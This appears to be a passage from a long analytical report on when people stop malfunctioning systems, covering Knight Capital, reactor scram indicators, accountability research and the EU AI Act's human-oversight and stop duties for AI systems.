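The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The order contains no evidence that anyone wanted to disconnect SMARS but was afraid to. The staff seem to have treated the problem as one to repair, as the group at the Richmond refinery did with the leaking pipe. A simple rule, such as disconnecting after five minutes of unexplained trading, would have given them a reason to stop first and investigate afterwards. If losses had built up evenly, at about $10 million a minute, that rule would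 have limited them to roughly $50 million. That estimate is rough because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could unwind its positions.

An automatic limit would have been better still. The unwanted positions were more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit, so even a trigger set far above that limit would have caught them. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed the system responsible but didn't ask whether other systems could send orders by mistake.

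SMARS did limit its trades to prices within 9.5 per cent of the best price in the market. This limit missed errors that moved prices less, and it didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks. The rule was already in force on the day of the accident, so a legal duty to have controls had not been enough to prevent it.

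European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 are more specific. A firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. Its monitoring system must alert staff within five seconds of an unusual event, and its compliance staff must have access to the kill function or direct contact with someone who does. But the rules set no deadline for staff to respond, requiring only that they do so "in a timely manner".

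| Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What the deadline doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pipelines | The company concludes that the pipe has burst | 30 minutes to close the valves | Time spent reaching that conclusion |
| North American grid | The grid exceeds a critical limit | At most 30 minutes to get back within it | Failures that spread faster |
| EU algorithmic trading | An unusual trading event | Five seconds to alert staff | Time staff take to respond |
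| TAKE IT DOWN Act | A platform receives a valid request | 48 hours to remove the image | Harm while the image is still online |

The European rules would probably have led Knight to stop its faulty trading in less than 45 minutes, since alerts sent within five seconds are harder to overlook than the e-mails that went unread. But cancelling outstanding orders doesn't undo completed trades, and a faulty program can send new orders. There is no good before-and-after study of whether firms now stop faulty algorithms sooner, partly because firms have little to report when they stop one within seconds.

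### Letting the equipment decide

People can ignore a limit, as most airline crews do when the rules require a go-around and Enbridge's staff did with their ten-minute deadline. An automatic trip doesn't depend on anyone obeying a rule during an emergency. In a chemical plant, the system that trips the process is usually separate from the one that runs it, so that one fault can't disable both.

The main objection to automatic triggers is that they can cause needless shutdowns. A faulty sensor can shut down a healthy plant, and the shutdown may create new dangers. Plants often deal with this by installing three sensors and tripping only when at least two agree. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false signal in a year and a 2 per cent chance of missing a real danger, and that the sensors fail independently.

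| What trips the plant | Chance of a needless trip in a year | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, with no others installed | 1% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0008% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| All three together | 0.0001% | 6% |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree is better on both counts than relying on one, because the extra sensors add information. The advantage shrinks if the sensors share a weakness, such as a blocked pipe or a technician's mistake in setting all three.

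Some companies have avoided automatic shutdowns because a false trigger could cause damage. A US government audit office found no operator of an oil or other hazardous-liquid pipeline that had installed automatic shut-off valves, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Emergency Preparedness and Response*. Operators said an unexpected closure could send pressure waves through the pipe. Some gas companies had developed procedures to prevent accidental closures, so the objection may depend on whether the pipe carries liquid or gas.

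Frequent false alarms also tempt people to switch the protection off. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon, testified in 2010 that the rig's general alarm was set not to sound automatically. Williams said managers didn't want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. That may have been a reasonable concern, but it meant that when the sensors sent warnings to a control panel, a person had to sound the alarm, a step the designers had automated.

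### Stock markets and software releases

Stock exchanges adopted automatic halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. No official has to decide whether a fall is bad enough to stop trading, or face angry investors afterwards for deciding wrongly.

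The 7 per cent trigger stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and the market's fall didn't reach 13 per cent before the close on any of them. The pauses may have calmed traders, but prices might have steadied without them. Circuit breakers wouldn't have helped Knight, whose errors moved individual stocks without bringing down the whole market.

A badly chosen limit can make a market fall worse, as happened in China. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 per cent fall in share prices and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Both were triggered on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, when the market closed after less than half an hour of trading. Because the two limits were so close together, investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, before the second limit locked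 them in. Regulators suspended the system that night. Share prices had also been falling for other reasons, so the limits probably didn't cause the whole decline.

Google uses a slower trigger to decide when to stop changing its software. Each service has a reliability target and an "error budget", which is the amount of failure the target permits. A service with a 99.9 per cent target can be down for about 40 minutes in four weeks. Under an example policy Google has published, a team that uses up its budget must stop releasing new features until the service is back on target. Urgent repairs and security fixes can still go ahead.

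The service keeps running during a freeze, so a freeze costs much less than shutting down a plant. It also settles a recurring dispute between developers, who want to release features, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. Because both sides accepted the target beforehand, they don't have to argue about whether the next release is too risky. Developers also have a reason to be careful earlier in the month, because their mistakes use up the time they need for later releases.

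The published policy lets a team keep releasing features when a freeze would be pointless, for example when a company-wide network failure used up the team's error budget. Disagreements go to a senior executive, who could weaken the policy by granting exceptions whenever a launch is important. A team could also choose a reliability target so low that it never runs out of budget. Google's guidance explains the reasoning well but offers no controlled comparison of outages with and without a freeze. Teams that adopt error budgets also usually improve their monitoring at the same time, which makes the effect of the freeze hard to isolate.

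## Who should answer for a needless stop, and who for a missed one?

Automatic limits trigger some halts, but people still decide many others, and their employers and regulators judge those decisions afterwards, commonly by counting halts. A count of emergency shutdowns shows how often a plant gets into trouble, but if it includes shutdowns that operators order themselves, it also gives them a reason not to order one. The American nuclear industry and its regulator argued about this for more than a decade.

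### Counting reactor shutdowns

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, triggered automatically by an instrument reading or manually by an operator. In September 1989 Zack Pate asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop tracking and publishing manual scrams. Pate was president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that promotes safety. His letter is attached to Taylor's *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (1989).

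Pate didn't object to all counting. INPO encouraged plants to reduce automatic scrams, and the number per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988. But it didn't publish counts of manual scrams, because it didn't want operators to worry about ordering a scram that seemed warranted. Pate wrote that operators had been slow to scram in several events since early 1988, but conceded that nobody could directly attribute the delays to pressure from the NRC.

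The letter's best evidence came from a plant where staff became reluctant to report faults after an NRC regional office pressed it to reduce its backlog of repair orders. INPO's evaluators then found that an unusually large share of the defects they identified weren't in the repair system. INPO wanted to keep such indicators in the industry's hands, so it had a reason to choose unflattering examples. James Taylor, the NRC's acting executive director for operations, told the commissioners that NRC staff were not generally misusing the figures, but promised clearer guidance.

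The dispute returned in 2000, when the NRC began a new system of oversight that rates reactors partly on

*unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 / hours of operation*

Seven thousand hours is about a year's running for a reactor that operates 80 per cent of the time. A score above 3 moves a reactor out of the best category. A reactor that ran for 8,400 hours with three scrams would score 2.5. A fourth scram would raise its score to 3.3, even if an operator had ordered it for a good reason.

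NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) described an alternative indicator proposed by the industry, "unplanned reactor shutdowns". It counted any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions, by any means, if the reactor shut down within 15 minutes of the operators or equipment starting the process. The name avoided the word "scram", but an operator who ordered a scram in an emergency would still add to the count. The indicator could also have rewarded slow shutdowns, since one that took 16 minutes wouldn't count.

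Twenty-one reactors tried the alternative for six months from October 2000. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) reported that both indicators picked up the same eight scrams. NRC staff also checked the industry's 92 scrams from 2000, before the trial, and found 13 that the alternative would probably have missed. With a simple clarification, it would have counted six of them, but nobody could find a simple clarification that would capture the other seven. The NRC kept the old indicator and noted that the alternative did not resolve the concern about hesitant operators.

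The trial couldn't have tested that concern anyway. The NRC went on assessing the pilot plants by the old indicator and set no thresholds for the new one, so their operators had as much reason to hesitate as before. Comparing two counts of scrams also misses scrams that should have happened but didn't. Finding them would require searching plant records for times when conditions warranted a scram and measuring how long the operator took to act.

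The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, publishes the detailed counting rules. A later NEI revision excluded manual scrams at or below 35 per cent power that are part of a normal shutdown, but otherwise the rules have changed little. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, an NEI proposal to abolish a different indicator, Riti (2026) confirms that the main indicator still covers both manual and automatic scrams.

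Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, has an indicator closer to what INPO wanted. The formula in its *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* includes only automatic trips, so an operator who sees a trip coming can keep it out of the figure by shutting down first. That encourages early stops, but it can also make a troubled plant look better than it is.

American operators may not have been as timid as INPO feared. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the average number of scrams a year since 2020 is about half what it was in the system's first five years. That drop alone could mean that plants improved or that operators became more reluctant to scram. But precursors, the events and equipment faults that could contribute to a serious accident, also fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years. If operators had been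 avoiding necessary scrams, precursors would probably have become more common. The comparison is imperfect because some scrams are themselves precursors.

### Judging the result or the decision

The scram indicator counts a shutdown as a bad result, whatever the operator knew at the time. Psychologists call this outcome accountability, or judging people by what happened. Process accountability means judging them by how they decided, including what they knew, what they checked and whether their choice was reasonable. By that standard, an operator who orders a needless halt may still have decided well.

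Auditors face a similar problem when they investigate something suspicious and find nothing wrong. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer, 2019), 89 senior auditors rated a junior called Sam, who had noticed an inconsistency in a client's revenue and gone well over budget to investigate it. Some read that Sam had found a significant error, and others that the accounts were correct. On a scale from −5 to 5, the first group gave Sam an average rating of 3.26 and the second group 1.65.

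Even the lower rating was above "met expectations", so it was weaker praise rather than a reprimand. But the difference could affect a promotion, and it depended on something Sam could not have known before investigating.

Explaining the decision didn't close the gap. Some of the seniors saw a note in the budget file on why the extra work had been necessary. They were more likely to see the overrun as a normal cost of an audit, but they rated Sam much the same. In an earlier experiment, consulting the supervisor during the investigation also made little difference. Keeping the result from the reviewer may work better. A plant could give a reviewer the alarm log only up to the halt, and ask for a judgement before revealing what engineers found afterwards.

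Judging people on how they decide might also change their decisions. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to stop people from putting more money into a losing course of action. Participants who expected to be judged on how they decided became less committed to it, while those who expected to be judged on the results tended to become more committed. Making failure less threatening also worked well, as did setting a minimum target in advance and changing course if the project missed it.

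In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability and concluded that having to justify a decision improves people's thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. The people asking for the justification should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how the decision is made. The decision-maker also shouldn't know which answer they prefer. A shift supervisor whose manager obviously wants the plant to keep running does know, and may just look for reasons not to stop it.

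The experimental support has since weakened. In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated Simonson and Staw's study, matching its materials and procedures as closely as possible, and found no effect of either kind of accountability. A second experiment, with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, also found no effect. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts, lists no successful replication. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, also found no effect of either kind of accountability in two experiments on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

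In a more encouraging experiment by Markman and Tetlock, people accountable for their process put less money into investments that had nearly failed than did people accountable only for results. A pilot judged on process might likewise treat a landing that almost went wrong as a warning rather than a success. But since other findings have failed to replicate, researchers should repeat this experiment before an airline relies on it.

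Process accountability is therefore easier to defend as fair treatment than as a proven way to improve people's judgement. It also affects operators' incentives, because if reviewers do ignore the outcome, operators face no greater penalty for a reasonable halt that proves needless than for one that prevents a disaster.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

A fair review also has to consider how much control the person had. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

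In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, notes that the car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and that public discussion largely concerned the television programme Vasquez was streaming. Uber reached a civil settlement with the family. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

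Vasquez deserved some of the blame. The job was to watch the road, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. But they also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. It also supervised its drivers poorly, even though people tend to lose concentration when they watch a mostly reliable machine for hours. Only Uber could have made the arrangement safer for all its cars and drivers.

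Prosecuting a driver might persuade others to put their phones away. It is less likely to prevent an honest lapse in attention, because nobody weighs the penalty before failing to notice something. The threat of punishment works on people who see a danger and are deciding what to do. If workers often don't see the danger, the employer has to change the job.

American courts often judge negligence by a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. If the precaution is a halt, this is equivalent to the organisation's stopping threshold in the earlier model. Htin, a lawyer, argues that the formula does not work for some overseers. If a hospital uses an AI because it can detect tumours that people cannot see, no amount of effort will let a doctor check its answer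 by eye.

Htin would move more of the responsibility to companies. A company that uses an AI system would be negligent if it assigned someone to supervise the system without designing the job around what people can do. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would give companies a reason to fix problems that an overseer can't. But a company might produce all the right documents without making its system much safer.

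### Doctors who overrule an AI

Htin also describes a trap for social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates. Experiments with mock jurors have tested whether doctors face the same trap.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor whose patient came to harm. An AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted the advice than towards those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual treatment, participants were no more lenient towards doctors who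 rejected the advice and gave standard treatment than towards those who accepted it.

So the doctor who departed from both the machine and normal practice was in the weakest position. An operator who halts a plant while its monitoring software shows nothing wrong is in a similar position, especially if halts are rare there. The comparison is loose, though, because the patient was harmed in all four stories, whereas a needless halt usually just costs money, so the operator is more likely to answer to a manager than to a jury.

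A study of radiologists' liability is closer to a missed stop. In 2025 Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed version, 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent when the AI had found it. In the cancer version, about 64 per cent did so when the AI had also missed the cancer and 79 per cent when it had found it.

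The radiologist therefore looked considerably worse after ignoring a machine's correct warning, but was little protected when the machine had made the same mistake. As a rough illustration, suppose that ignoring a warning raises an operator's chance of being blamed after an accident from 50 to 73 per cent. In the earlier example, the operator's stopping threshold would then fall from 21 to 15 per cent. Warnings could encourage halts in this way even if operators learned nothing new from them.

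That is useful if the warnings are usually right. If most are false, operators may halt just to protect themselves. Bernstein and colleagues found that jurors in the brain-bleed case were less likely to side with the patient when they knew how often the AI raised false alarms. An organisation that wants operators to use judgement should therefore record its system's error rate before anything goes wrong, so that an operator who reasonably discounts a warning has evidence to point to.

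Both studies asked individuals for a quick opinion on a short scenario. Real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, any of which could change the percentages.

### Protecting honest stops and reviewing decisions to continue

The simplest way to protect people who stop a process is to promise that nobody will suffer for a halt made in good faith, as some airlines do for go-arounds. The organisation then answers for any such halt that proves needless, and accepts the loss as a normal part of operating safely.

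Such a promise is hard to keep. The auditors' supervisors probably thought they were being fair to Sam, and a manager could obey a no-blame rule while quietly thinking less of people whose halts turned out to be needless. The rule could also protect incompetence. Someone who halts a unit five times because they misread the same gauge needs training, but may see it as punishment. A sensible rule would allow retraining but keep it out of decisions about pay and promotion.

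A no-blame rule also does nothing about people who keep a process running when they shouldn't. Most organisations examine those decisions only after an accident. At American nuclear plants, every unplanned scram leads to at least a follow-up inspection, as Riti explains. A decision to keep running usually leads to one only if something else goes wrong. An operator who dislikes inspections therefore has a reason not to scram, even if no inspector ever criticises a scram.

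An organisation could correct this by reviewing a sample of decisions to continue, including those that ended well. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, it has removed the extra penalty for needless stops, so any halt causes the operator trouble equivalent to losing one week's pay. It then reviews one in five decisions to continue and docks four weeks' pay from any operator found to have ignored a danger above 1 per cent. This adds an average of 0.8 weeks' pay to the operator's expected loss from ignoring such a danger, which is enough to lower the operator's threshold for halting from 5 to 1 per cent. Without the reviews, achieving the same effect would require raising the penalty after an accident from 40 weeks' pay to 200.

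Small, frequent penalties also let people learn from their mistakes before anyone gets hurt. But the example assumes that a reviewer can tell a 2 per cent danger from a 0.5 per cent one, which is optimistic. Reviewers could judge only the clearer cases, and most reviews should probably end in a conversation rather than a fine. Reviewers also need to see the conditions people worked under. Otherwise crews will learn to fill in the paperwork, as the water-repair crews did with impossible checklists.

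Reviews also take time. The NRC staff's proposals of February 2026, together with changes already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. King justifies the cut by citing the industry's improved performance, and the staff plan to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. But with fewer hours, inspectors may find it harder to look for poor decisions that didn't produce a scram or other recorded event.

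### Fines for misuse

A promise not to punish honest stops does not protect people who stop a process for fun. British railways have long threatened them with fines. Perez found that the 1933 alarm handle carried a notice of a £5 penalty for improper use. The Gazette (2019), an Essex newspaper, gave the current maximum as £1,000 and reported 219 alarm activations without good reason on Greater Anglia trains in 2018.

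The fine has not ended the problem. RailStaff reported 89 activations on the same operator's trains between 1 April and 4 September 2021, or about 200 a year at that rate. That figure includes activations that weren't malicious, and passenger numbers were unusual during the pandemic, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. The totals also don't show how many people the fine deterred. Its effect probably depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. If one offender in 50 paid the full £1,000, the average cost of pulling the alarm would be £20.

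Some supposed misuse is also not misuse. About 13 per cent of the 2021 activations came from passengers who wanted help. Hello Rayo's *Passengers 'pulling the cord' delay trains* (2022) reports that South Western Railway counted 176 incorrect activations between December 2021 and May 2022, which caused 1,825 minutes of delay. The company's examples, listed in Hello Rayo's *South Western Railway*, included a passenger who said they had dropped their phone out of a window and another who was worried about an unattended bag.

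The unattended bag delayed the train by 17 minutes, but it is a poor example of misuse. The company would have preferred the passenger to find the guard, contact the police or wait for the next station. That is reasonable advice for someone who thinks the bag is probably lost property, but a passenger who seriously fears a bomb may not want to wait. Publicly listing such a case as misuse could discourage the next worried passenger from using the alarm. A railway could count hoaxes, requests for help and honest mistakes separately, and fine people only for hoaxes. A clearly marked help button would also give passengers who need assistance an alternative to the alarm.

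If nobody knows who stopped a machine, a person injured by the stop may go uncompensated. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), which Perez cites, a customer fell when a department-store escalator stopped suddenly. Maryland's highest court refused to infer that the store was negligent, because anyone could have pressed the emergency button. The customer had even less control over the button than the store did, though it would be unfair to blame the store for a stranger's prank. A compensation fund or insurance policy could pay for such injuries without proof of fault, and would not give the store a reason to hide the button.

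### A stop-holder outside the production chain

An organisation can also give stop authority to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on output, such as a safety engineer who reports directly to the board. That person has less to lose by halting production and no earlier decision to defend. Research on escalating commitment gives this idea some support. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) studied a working organisation instead of a laboratory, and found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. But Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 test of a change of responsibility had mixed results, according to the replication catalogue's entry on Staw.

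The outsider's main weakness is knowing less about the process. Suppose that operators notice 90 per cent of dangers but halt only when the chance of an accident exceeds 21 per cent, while an outside safety engineer notices half of them but halts when the chance exceeds 1 per cent. The engineer alone would catch half of the moderate dangers (those between the two thresholds), which the operators would let pass, but only half of the worst. If both can order a halt and they notice dangers independently, they will catch half of the moderate dangers and 95 per cent of the worst. So both should have stop authority.

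Under this arrangement, operators may leave difficult decisions to the engineer, especially if the engineer is on site and they would rather not annoy their manager. The engineer might also halt the plant too readily, since someone else pays for the lost output. The engineer should therefore have to justify both needless and missed stops to a reviewer who has no production target to meet and who judges each decision on the evidence available at the time.

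## Can the people who oversee AI systems afford to stop them?

A safety engineer who reports to the board can halt a plant without risking a production bonus. Few people who oversee AI systems are that independent. These overseers are doctors, benefits officers, case managers and programmers, and they often work under targets set on the assumption that the system is right. Once its main oversight rules take effect, the European Union's AI Act will require that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't clearly protect them from retaliation by their employer.

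### A stop button and someone to press it

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and access to public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

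Reversing an output is very different from interrupting the system. When a benefits officer overrides one decision, the system can still make the same mistake about the next claimant. Halting the system protects every later claimant too, but it is far more disruptive than a single override because it also delays all the correct decisions.

*Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the deployer to supply overseers who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly tell the provider and the authorities. This duty falls on the organisation, and the article sets no fixed number of hours for the suspension. It also doesn't settle whether an overseer may suspend the system without asking a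 manager first.

A company could therefore give overseers formal authority in their job descriptions and then lower their performance ratings for every needless stop. Neither article expressly forbids this, although a court might decide that overseers treated this way lack the necessary support. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but stopping a system doesn't count as reporting a breach.

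The Act does set fixed deadlines for reporting. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a likely link to its system, and at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

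In an ordinary case, up to 22 days could pass between someone noticing the harm and the authority acting. A faulty system that screens 1,000 job applications a day could process 22,000 in that time unless the deployer suspended it. The reporting deadlines may still help the next company that uses the same system, but the first company has to rely on its own overseers.

### Which duties apply now

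The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm COBALT, an amending law that postponed most of them took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The amendment doesn't list the article on incident reports among the rules it postpones. But the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank tre that duty as starting on the same later dates as the postponed rules. This seems right, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, as the law firm Freshfields points out, and it already applies. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’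 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on such models since August 2026.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Build in a stop procedure and a way to override outputs | Provider of a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, benefits and policing; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
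| Assign competent overseers with authority and support | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same dates |
| Suspend a system that may present a risk | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days | Provider of a high-risk system | The same dates, on Latvijas Banka's reading |
| Report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Provider of the model | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
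| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |

The last duty used to be stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations previously had to take measures to ensure their staff had sufficient knowledge. They now have to support staff in developing that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

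The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A job centre that installs a profiling tool in mid-2027 could therefore run it for three years without the overseers the Act requires, and a private employer could keep using an old hiring tool without them indefinitely if nobody redesigned it.

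The delay is defensible. If companies had been required to comply before anyone had worked out what a suitable stop procedure looks like, many would probably have written a policy and changed little else. Deployers can appoint overseers with real authority before the rules apply, but they have less reason to.

### Stop requirements in other AI laws

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI governance and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or make stopping possible. The seven are the EU AI Act, a California law on AI transparency, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law.

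Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which qualifies. Counting them as one entry would raise the proportion from 17.5 per cent to 25 per cent (seven of 28). Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI. Texas, for example, requires officials to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that isn't in safe condition. The survey may therefore make AI that controls physical machinery look less regulated than it is.

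Of the seven laws, only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four provide for stopping a service or a flow of illegal content, or for withdrawing a customer's licence.

The older Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function it never had to install.

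Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns the responsibility more completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension. The EU AI Act doesn't let public authorities use the stop button themselves. They can order a recall, which may include disabling a system already in use. But the operator of a system that breaks the rules may have up to 15 working days to comply, so any faster stop depends on the deployer and its overseers.

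### Three systems that staff could override

People who can overrule an automated system may rarely do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories by age, education, work history and other data. The category determined how much help they received. Advisers could change it, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

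Advisers struggled to intervene because they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change a category, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions. The paper adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

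The low rate doesn't by itself prove that advisers were afraid to override the algorithm. Some may have agreed with it, and others may have adjusted a client's answers to get the category they wanted, which would leave no override on record. But the incentives clearly favoured leaving the result alone. Advisers might have to justify changing a category, but could blame the computer if they accepted a bad one. In the earlier model, if an operator is never blamed for carrying on (*d* = 0), the stopping threshold rises above 100 per cent, so an adviser who cared only about consequences at work would never override anything.

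NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's prediction, down from 3 per cent previously. A lawsuit by patients' families alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who deviated from the predictions.

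On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target instead applied to the average across a caseload, a case manager with 25 such patients could allow five extra days in total. One patient who needed an extra week would exceed that allowance, and the case manager would have to shorten another patient's stay to meet the target. Staff would formally be free to disagree with the algorithm, but could rarely do so and still meet the target.

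UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides what it covers, and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling didn't decide whether the algorithm had replaced doctors' judgement, as the families allege. They also claim that patients won about 90 per cent of their appeals. That would be troubling, but it isn't the algorithm's overall error rate, because very few patients appealed and those who did may have had the strongest cases.

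In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the fault lay in the method itself. From 2015 to 2019 the government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported with their tax records. Tax records gave income for a whole year, so the system often spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, and the government would demand repayment of benefits they were entitled to.

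The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper check, and that they worked under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

Some officials did object. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the averaging method was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers didn't disclose the problem. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials that the department was pursuing people for money they didn't owe. The scheme carried on, and Taylor left the department that year. The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case.

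Taylor recognised the fault and was willing to speak up, but didn't have the power to halt the scheme. Similarly, the Polish advisers could change one person's category, but only a court or the government could end the profiling. Correcting a bad method one case at a time is slow even for a brave employee, who has to defend each correction separately.

### What overseers need

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for effective oversight that the philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. An overseer needs causal power, meaning some way to intervene, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it. They also need self-control, which they would lack if they were drunk or exhausted, and "fitting intentions", meaning the motivation to do the job properly.

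This list separates problems that a stop button can solve from ones that it can't. But "fitting intentions" can make an employer's failure look like a flaw in the employee's character. The EDPS uses Robodebt as its example of missing intentions, though it also explains that management's targets caused the problem. An employee who doesn't care about claimants may approve a false debt, and so may one who cares but fears missing a target. Ethics training might help the first employee, but the employer needs to change the target to help the second.

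The EDPS paper comes closer to addressing what overseers personally risk when it lists false assumptions about oversight. One is that overseers have the authority to decide. The paper notes that they may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. It argues that people can exercise real control only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences from their employer.

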